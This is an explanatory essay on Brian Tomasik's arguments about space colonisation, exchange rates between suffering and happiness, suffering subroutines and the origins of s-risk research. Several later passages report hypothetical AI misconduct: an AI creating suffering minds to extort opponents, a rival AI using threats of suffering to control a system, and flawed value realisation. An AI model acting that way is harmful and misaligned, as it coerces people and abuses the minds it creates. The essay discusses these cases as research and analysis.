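At the low end of Tomasik's range, one minute of burning outweighs anything less than a thousand years of happy life, or about 526 million minutes. Tomasik later suggested that most people would accept a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. If they would accept it for one week, or about 10,000 minutes, his rate is roughly 52,000 times theirs.

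In a civilisation of ten billion people, nearly all of them happy, about a million would have to be in that kind of agony at every moment to cancel out everyone else's happiness at the ordinary rate. At Tomasik's rate, 19 would be enough. Two people using these different rates could therefore agree on every fact about the civilisation, including that a thousand of its members were burning at any given time, and still disagree about whether it was wonderful or catastrophic.

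The rate applies only to pain of that intensity. Someone who demands a thousand years of happiness to make up for a minute of burning might accept a headache in return for a pleasant afternoon. A future full of boredom and minor frustration could therefore be good by Tomasik's standards if it contained almost no agony. Even a classical utilitarian would require many happy minutes to balance one minute of burning, and we cannot tell how much of Tomasik's 526 million minutes reflects the intensity of the pain and how much reflects extra moral weight.

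Under Tomasik's exchange rate, a very small amount of agony can make a mostly happy future negative on balance. Tomasik came to accept that, at ordinary exchange rates, the future's expected happiness is between 2 and 50 times its expected suffering. At the most favourable figure, there are 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. If one-thousandth of that suffering is as intense as burning, Tomasik's rate gives that portion 52,000 times the weight it has at the ordinary rate. It then counts for 52 units, which outweighs all the happiness.

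Evidence about how common extreme suffering will be matters to both sides, but studying brains or computers won't settle how many happy years should outweigh a minute of being burned at the stake. Tomasik thought his side had different intuitions, not that it was more correct in any absolute sense. So even if Shulman was right about the physics of pleasure and pain, Tomasik might still have no reason to welcome the future.

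### Tomasik's 75% estimate

In March 2013, Tomasik estimated that space colonisation had about a 75% chance of causing more suffering than it prevented. This estimate does not count happiness. The distinction confused even his friends when he later asked whether colonisation would cause "net suffering". Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, saw a 1% chance that it would bring more suffering than happiness, but a 99% chance that it would increase suffering. A person can therefore accept Tomasik's 75% and still think colonisation would be wonderful.

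Tomasik listed the ways in which colonisation might reduce suffering and asked whether each was at least as likely to increase it. He began with Östman's hope of rescuing alien wildlife. We have found no aliens, and any that exist may be more like bacteria than animals. Space travel is slow, and environmentalists might want us to leave alien habitats alone. But we already know that animals on Earth can suffer. Tomasik thought more planets could support life than already have it, and that small capsules carrying microbes would be easier to send than rescue missions. The lack of known aliens and the suffering of animals on Earth are evidence, but the claims about which missions people would support are guesses about the politics of a hypothetical civilisation.

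Tomasik (2011) added a stronger argument in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which he revised until 2019. Life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that collected much more of it could run vastly more minds than biology ever has. He expected this extra computation to add more suffering than humans would remove, even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and humans were committed to helping them. The energy figures are ordinary physics, but the conclusion also depends on a judgement that at least a small share of the computation would involve suffering.

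Tomasik also suggested that humans, who may be more compassionate than the average alien civilisation, could offer aliens resources in return for running fewer painful simulations. Hedonic Treader had doubted in 2011 that such trade would work, because civilisations so far apart would probably be at very different stages of technology. Tomasik worried that humans would run simulations too, and that the minds in them would be more likely than those in alien simulations to suffer in ways we recognise. Nobody has evidence about alien compassion, so both halves of this comparison are speculation.

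Tomasik's strangest consideration came from theories of rational choice on which an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar minds will decide. If humans refrained from colonising space, similar aliens might be more likely to refrain too. He thought fewer aliens would resemble us closely enough to colonise space and then police it for suffering, so the argument made colonisation look worse. In the later essay he judged the point "probably pretty weak", because distant civilisations' decisions are unlikely to be strongly linked.

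The later essay also examines whether humans should colonise space to stop less compassionate aliens from doing so, a possibility Carey had raised in 2012. Suppose alien colonisation would cause one unit of suffering and colonisation guided by human values would cause half a unit. If humans were certain to keep control, it would be better for them to go first whenever the chance of aliens coming later was above 50%. But if there is an even chance that a rogue AI or competition displaces human values, with results as bad as alien colonisation, the expected harm of going first rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. Going first would then be better only if the chance of aliens coming later was above 75%, which Tomasik found hard to defend. He acknowledged that other inputs could reverse the result and gave this as a main reason for his uncertainty.

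Tomasik did not calculate the 75% by assigning each of these steps a probability and combining them, and he gave about 70% both in another essay that month and in the later version of his argument. The figure is best read as a summary of his impressions. His conclusion that colonisation would increase total suffering is still plausible, mainly because of the energy argument. A civilisation with billions of times more minds would need to be extraordinarily good at preventing suffering for the total to fall.

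Someone who agreed with him would not have to oppose work against extinction. In the other March essay, Tomasik gave colonisation an expected value of −0.4, based on a 70% chance of a bad result (−1) and a 30% chance of a good one (+1). He then imagined eliminating a 0.4% risk that nuclear winter would permanently end technological progress. This would make colonisation more likely, with an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. But it would also avert a 16% risk of nuclear wars that civilisation would survive. If such a war made the future 5% more barbaric, and colonisation had a 20% chance, the expected benefit would be 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2, which is also 0.0016.

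Tomasik admitted that he had rigged the numbers to cancel out, and on 19 March he wrote that he had become less convinced by the essay. His example still shows that a project can reduce expected suffering even if it makes colonisation more likely. He was unwilling to increase the risk of extinction, whatever his estimate, and preferred to cooperate with people who wanted to settle space.

### Survive first, decide later?

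A common response to this uncertainty is to keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide. Extinction is irreversible, while a surviving civilisation can study the question for centuries and stop if colonisation looks harmful. It might also discover new ways to reduce suffering. Supporters call this benefit "option value".

Tomasik replied that the argument assumes our descendants will do the right thing. If they discovered a huge new source of computing power, he expected most of them to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. People generally want to promote life and consciousness, so those who would rather hold back from creating more minds would probably fail to persuade them. He also thought waiting was risky for people who shared his concerns, because within a few decades it might be too late to influence the outcome.

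Option value is a real consideration because extinction can't be reversed. But it favours survival only if future people learn whether colonisation is harmful, care enough to act on what they learn, and can still stop. Competition could remove that ability, and launching self-copying probes might be as irreversible as extinction. More knowledge also won't settle disagreements over how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. A classical utilitarian can reasonably expect descendants with similar values to use the option well, but a negative-leaning utilitarian has much less reason to trust them. Tomasik later softened his position, suggesting that waiting and learning could benefit everyone if those worried about suffering received concessions in return.

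### Survival and quality in 2025

In February 2012, Stafforini had asked whether it was easier to change the chance of survival or the quality of what followed. Most extinction risk falls within the next few centuries or millennia, while future beings may live over billions of years. We usually have more influence over things close to us in time, so Stafforini concluded that preventing extinction should be easier than improving distant lives by a comparable amount. Tomasik called this a good case but replied that a change in humanity's values could last indefinitely if an AI preserved the new values.

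Effective altruists took up a similar question in March 2025 for the EA Forum's "Existential Choices Debate Week". Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, invited users to vote on whether an extra unit of effort does more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, calls these two targets "Surviving" and "Flourishing". It defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. The series argues that there is more room for improvement in Flourishing.

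The reason is that expected value is the product of the two. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 20% of the best achievable future, the expected value is 16%. Removing every existential risk would raise it only to 20%, while perfecting the future without making it any safer would raise it to 80%. This calculation measures how much room there is to improve, but not how much a year of work or a million dollars would achieve on either side, which was Stafforini's point.

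Hedonic Treader's question comes before this one. If Flourishing were −20%, the expected value would be −16%, and making survival certain would lower it to −20%. Someone who thinks the future is probably good can compare the two kinds of work by how much value each would add. For someone with Tomasik's exchange rate, raising the chance of survival could make matters worse, but work to improve the future would still be worth doing.

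## What suffering could advanced AI cause, and what did the posters propose to do?

In December 2011, Robert Wiblin, a writer on effective altruism, asked for examples of futures that would contain much suffering. Tomasik posted three on Felicifia. He meant them only to prompt other people's imagination and did not claim that they were the most likely dangers.

### Three scenarios

In one scenario, humans spread wild animals beyond Earth, perhaps by terraforming (altering a planet until Earth's life can survive there) or by sending out capsules of microbes that evolve into animals. Most wild animals die in pain soon after birth, and Tomasik guessed that few sentient species ever become intelligent enough to escape such conditions. Tomasik later thought terraforming might hardly matter, because it would take at least thousands of years, whereas human-level digital minds should take at most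 a few hundred to develop and would not need a habitable planet.

In another scenario, our descendants use vast computing power to simulate sentient beings. They might re-create their ancestors' history, including its death camps. Scientists exploring the range of possible minds might simulate an even larger number of creatures that never existed. Many of these would be reinforcement learners, which try out actions and repeat the ones that bring reward. A simulated mouse of this kind might be aware enough to feel terror when a cat catches it. Tomasik later added war planning to these examples. Game-playing programs choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, and an AI facing a real enemy might simulate whole battles this way, in enough detail that the simulated soldiers could suffer.

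Tomasik credited the last scenario, suffering subroutines, to Shulman. A subroutine is a component of a larger program. An advanced AI might use enormous numbers of simple reinforcement learners for complex calculations. If they resembled the pain systems in our brains closely enough, they might suffer, even though nobody intended it. People competing for profit and power would have little reason to replace them with more humane alternatives. Shulman added that without such competition, humane motives could prevent this suffering.

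The wild-animal scenario needs no new assumption about consciousness, but the other two assume that a computer program can suffer. Tomasik defended that possibility in Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), where he debates an imaginary sceptic called Alice. She asks why the parts of a unified AI would be anything more than unfeeling tools. He replies with the global-workspace theory, which holds that many unconscious processes in the brain compete to have their message broadcast to all the others, and that this broadcast is consciousness. An AI studying physics might similarly divide the work among research teams that compete for computing power and announce their discoveries to one another.

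Tomasik admits that news reporting and stock exchanges also fit this pattern, and says he does not know whether they are conscious. Many readers will conclude that broadcasting information is not enough to produce feeling. The dialogue also leaves open how to count sufferers when one conscious system contains many smaller ones. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik 2014) argued that even existing reinforcement-learning programs have a very small but nonzero ethical importance. If an AI ran trillions of them, their combined importance would be large enough to matter.

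By contrast, the philosopher David Pearce conjectures in slides on HedWeb that classical digital computers cannot combine separate pieces of information into a single experience, and so cannot feel anything. If he is right, only the wild-animal scenario could cause suffering.

Researchers can now at least measure how AI systems behave. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports several independent measures of "functional wellbeing" in language models, which agree more closely as models get larger. The researchers found a zero point separating good experiences from bad, and the models tried to end the bad ones when they could. The researchers say these systems are not necessarily conscious. Their results make it harder to dismiss a model's complaints as random noise, but do not show whether it feels anything.

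### Would digital workers need pain?

Felicifia's users had already discussed one version of this problem in April 2011. The economist Robin Hanson had described a future economy run by "ems", digital copies of human brains. Because anyone could copy a worker cheaply, competition would push wages down to the cost of running a copy. Hedonic Treader asked how much of such an economy could run on "carrots" and how much would need "sticks".

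Pearce's answer was "gradients of bliss", meaning that a mind could be guided entirely by differences between good states, with a mistake feeling less wonderful instead of painful. Hedonic Treader suggested testing the idea on suffocation, asking whether a brain could respond to low oxygen with a strong, pleasurable desire to breathe instead of agony. If every useful function of pain had a substitute like this, an efficient civilisation would have no reason to use pain, except as a threat. Hedonic Treader thought this exception was serious because humans had often used torture as a weapon.

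A simple learning program shows both the appeal of Pearce's idea and its difficulty. Suppose the program receives a reward of 0 for a correct move and −1 for a mistake. If we add 10 to both, the rewards become 10 and 9. The program will learn the same behaviour because the gap between them is unchanged, provided it cannot collect more reward by dragging out the task. If negative rewards made an experience bad, programmers could abolish suffering this way. But a program that has learned to predict 10 might register 9 as a loss, and if suffering depends on receiving less than expected, the change would not reduce it.

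Östman was fairly optimistic about ems. Hanson himself expected them to be happy, and Östman argued that employers would copy the most productive workers, who were more likely to be dedicated workaholics than miserable slaves. His main worry was that "crude behavioristic learning methods" might work better for demanding tasks. Tomasik said this was what he had in mind too. He also worried about programs that improve minds by evolution, creating a great many and keeping the few that cope best. Evolution in nature works the same way, and it causes wild animals to suffer.

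Östman's argument applies best to minds copied from people, since we know something about what motivates them. Even for these minds, Sotala and Gloor (2017) point out in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Hanson's optimism requires economic pressure and well-being to coincide. They cite Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds might prove more productive. For minds designed from scratch, they draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and resources. An AI that wanted obedient workers might find it useful for them to feel fear but not joy.

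### Human control or a paperclip maximiser?

Tomasik was not sure that an AI guided by human values would cause less suffering than a paperclip maximiser. A paperclip maximiser would run painful simulations without remorse, but only when they were useful, for example to learn about science or predict an opponent. Humans might run them for those reasons and also for entertainment, historical interest or love of nature. They would also favour minds like their own, and Tomasik argued that simulating cavemen, unlike simulating paperclips, causes suffering.

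It is hard to compare the suffering that a human-controlled AI and a paperclip maximiser would cause, because nobody knows how many minds each would create or what share of them would suffer. As an invented example, suppose the human-controlled AI creates 100 trillion minds and 1% of them suffer badly, while the paperclip maximiser creates 10 trillion and 20% suffer badly. The human-controlled AI then causes one trillion cases of severe suffering and the paperclip maximiser two trillion. If only 5% of the paperclip maximiser's minds suffer badly, its total falls to half a trillion and the ranking reverses.

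Tomasik considered whether a paperclip maximiser might destroy suffering alien wildlife without adding anything worse. He argued that any machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy would also do research, fight rivals and perhaps use subroutines that suffer. He later added that it would need large numbers of robots, engineers and scientists, some possibly sentient. He thought some indifferent AIs would cause much more suffering than a friendly one and others less, so he did not rank the two types. That seems right, though most people have other strong reasons to prefer an AI that does not kill them.

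Sotala and Gloor added that partial success in giving an AI human values could be dangerous. In "flawed realization", a term they take from Bostrom, an AI gets human values mostly right but contains an error that drastically changes the outcome. For example, it might give too much weight to the widespread belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Its goals would include creating minds like ours, unlike those of a paperclip maximiser, and it could treat those minds terribly. They also discuss Yudkowsky's worry that if an AI carried a complete description of human values, a small change could make it minimise those values instead of maximising them.

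Tomasik thought a superintelligence might not make these concerns irrelevant by discovering the moral truth and acting on it. He doubted that moral truths exist independently of what anyone cares about, since we can explain the world more simply without them. He also argued that knowing what is right doesn't necessarily motivate someone to do it, and gave meat-eaters as an example.

The argument about motivation is the stronger of the two. Philosophers who believe in moral truth can reply to the appeal to simplicity, but they would still need to explain why knowing that truth would motivate a machine built to make paperclips. Some hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral reason without feeling some motivation to act on it. Meat-eating does not refute this view, because many meat-eaters would deny that animal suffering gives them a decisive reason to stop. But the view describes how reasons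 work in minds like ours, and relying on it for every possible machine would be reckless. A morally perfect AI might not satisfy Tomasik either, since the moral truth might turn out to be classical utilitarianism.

### Changing values before AI arrives

Tomasik's proposals in December 2012 followed from these doubts. He considered working towards a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single authority at the highest level of world decision-making. A singleton could restrain the competition that rewards whoever cares least about suffering. Building one would take an enormous worldwide effort, though Tomasik thought early research and publicity might have unusually large effects. But a singleton would also make human control of the future more likely, and he did not know whether that would be an improvement.

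He preferred to change what humans value, so that an AI reflecting human values would act more humanely. He wanted to promote sympathy for others' suffering, weaken sadism and the preference for leaving things as they are, and spread utilitarianism. It seemed especially valuable to him to promote concern for wild animals and for subroutines and other artificial minds that do not look or act like humans. He and some friends were setting up a charity for the wild-animal cause.

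Tomasik's donations already reflected this strategy. In April 2011 he wrote that he preferred to "punt on the question of existential risk" and give to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League. He hoped that people who learned to care about farmed animals would eventually care about wild ones, and that their descendants would take that concern into space. In 2009 he had similarly judged Vegan Outreach strongest at changing society's long-term attitudes.

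Hedonic Treader doubted that persuasion would be enough, expecting most people to keep making excuses for animal farming until they had cheap, good substitutes for meat. Only then, Hedonic Treader thought, would a democracy consider banning animal farming, and campaigns that made consumers feel guilty put people off. Östman was similarly sceptical about converting people to utilitarianism, because their resistance was deep and emotional.

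These were reasonable objections. Tomasik's plan relied on a leaflet about chickens influencing how an AI treats beings that do not yet exist, through several intermediate steps. If there were four steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, the plan would have a one-in-10,000 chance of working. The potential benefit could still justify the attempt, but that was the same reasoning that had troubled Karnofsky when he considered the Singularity Institute. Cheaper meat substitutes would help animals sooner, but people who stopped farming animals because it was no longer profitable might care no more about a suffering subroutine than they had before.

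### Why Tomasik did not oppose human survival

Tomasik thought space colonisation would probably increase suffering, but he chose to shape the future rather than try to make extinction more likely. He described his aim as reducing existential risk in Bostrom's broad sense, since a future full of suffering would also destroy much of the good that could come from life on Earth.

The final version of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a fuller argument for cooperation, which Tomasik credited to Shulman after first resisting it. He thought that others would keep developing AI and space travel whatever objectors did, and would end up with most of the world's power. Objectors had only a tiny chance of complete victory if they fought, he argued, but a much better chance of getting part of what they wanted through a compromise in which they accepted colonisation and its supporters took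 more precautions against suffering. A compromise would also turn out well if he was wrong and technology reduced suffering overall.

The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions. If two donors each give $1,000 to equally effective campaigns on opposite sides, they achieve nothing, but they could put the $2,000 into a project they both support. Tomasik compared such choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the best strategies never cheated first but did retaliate. Tomasik also feared that hostility would make "suffering reducers" a despised group and turn people against reducing suffering, a concern that almost everyone shares.

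Other writers gave reasons that depend less on bargaining. Timothy Chan, commenting in 2022 on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, wrote that some factors make both extinction and vast suffering more likely. Someone worried about suffering would then have a direct reason to reduce those factors. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that reduces one of these dangers without increasing the other, so that people with different values can support it together.

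### The critique of extrapolated human values

People often asked Tomasik why an AI could not work out the right policy on wild animals or simulations for itself. They had in mind "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should determine what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and then act on it.

Tomasik argued against relying on this in *CEV*, an essay another user posted for him on the discussion site LessWrong. The essay probably dates from late 2012 or 2013, since the comments cite a 2012 survey of the site's readers. Tomasik thought CEV would almost certainly never happen, because the first powerful AI would serve whichever army, company or small group controlled it. He guessed that such an AI was 50 to 100 years away. By then, a successful movement for wild animals might have made its concerns familiar even to generals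 and executives. If the AI arrived sooner, the movement would have much less time to succeed.

Tomasik also feared the values that CEV might produce. Its designers would have to decide whether to consult animals, or people who had died, and any choice would build in their own values. They would then face countless ways of extrapolating from what people currently think. Some conflicts might never disappear, since people who have thought hard about abortion still disagree. He did not want CEV to count the wishes of people who hoped to fill the universe with life, whatever the suffering. He even thought CEV might do harm by making a paperclip maximiser less likely.

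One commenter replied that a plan can be incomplete without being arbitrary. Cruel wishes, the commenter argued, might disappear as people learned more, or be outweighed by the victims' much stronger wish not to suffer. The commenter also warned that if designers began excluding values they disliked, every group would want to launch its own AI first, and the rush could be more dangerous than those values. This is a strong reply to Tomasik's wish to leave some people out, but it does less to show that a fair procedure would protect beings the designers never thought to consult.

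Tomasik later added a note saying that in 2013 and 2014 he had grown more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems. He still expected that nobody would carry out CEV in pure form, and worried about what it would conclude. But he now accepted that cooperation means giving up some of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing.

### How these ideas became s-risk research

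Tomasik's Foundational Research Institute, renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, worked on these concerns and came to call them "s-risks". Its 2016 essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, argued that people usually imagine either extinction or utopia and overlook futures in which humanity survives but suffering multiplies. The center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* credits the essay with defining s-risks as risks of "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* opposed the institute's methods but gave it much of the credit for any growing willingness to take s-risks seriously.

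Sotala and Gloor, who both worked there, turned the idea into an academic argument in 2017. They distinguish three kinds of outcome:

- In an "astronomical suffering outcome", enough people suffer terribly at some point to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, even if they are a small fraction of the population.
- In a "net suffering outcome", people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy lives at some point.
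- In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones across all the people who will ever live.

These categories help to show where people with different values agree. A classical utilitarian might accept the first outcome if it came with a much larger amount of happiness, but would always want to avoid the third. Suppose a civilisation has 10²⁰ members and nearly all are happy, but one in a million is in agony. That makes 10¹⁴ sufferers, roughly a thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. Whether their suffering exceeds all past suffering depends on which animals count, and it might not if insects can suffer.

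Sotala and Gloor cite Tomasik for suffering subroutines, so Shulman's suggestion can be traced through Tomasik to the academic literature. They discuss harmful simulations under Bostrom's term "mind crime". Their main additions are reasons an AI might cause suffering. It might care only about humans or only about its goal, or it might create suffering minds to extort concessions from an opponent who wants to prevent suffering. Hedonic Treader had raised a similar fear about torture as a weapon in 2011.

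They also shifted attention from society's values to the design of AI. They argue that giving an AI everything humans value is difficult, but that ensuring a failed AI does not cause vast suffering may be much easier. Designers could include a modest fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. They warn against choosing "reduce suffering" as that goal, since a rival AI could then control the system by threatening to create suffering. This is more practical advice than most of the Felicifia threads offered. Their claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction has weaker support. They describe plausible routes to disaster and draw parallels with factory farming and the slave trade, but do not estimate how likely any of these routes is.

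The institute has since moved further towards technical work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its research is mainly about preventing conflict and encouraging cooperation when powerful AI systems interact. Its *2025 Plans* made experiments with language models the largest part of its research and called for closer ties with AI companies and government safety institutes. In 2026 its website listed two research agendas, one on model personas, the characters that language models adopt, and one on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. For instance, two AIs might agree that if either carries out a threat, it will carry out a harmless substitute instead of the real one.

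The field is still small. In the review, the Center sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, and Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* names only one other organisation with s-risk research as its main focus, the Center for Reducing Suffering. The entry lists expanding the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, as another way to reduce s-risks. Tomasik had proposed much the same when he donated to Vegan Outreach.

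Academic philosophers have also taken up the concern for artificial minds. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that AI development is acceptable only if it avoids both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims can conflict, because controlling an AI to keep humans safe might involve mistreating it.
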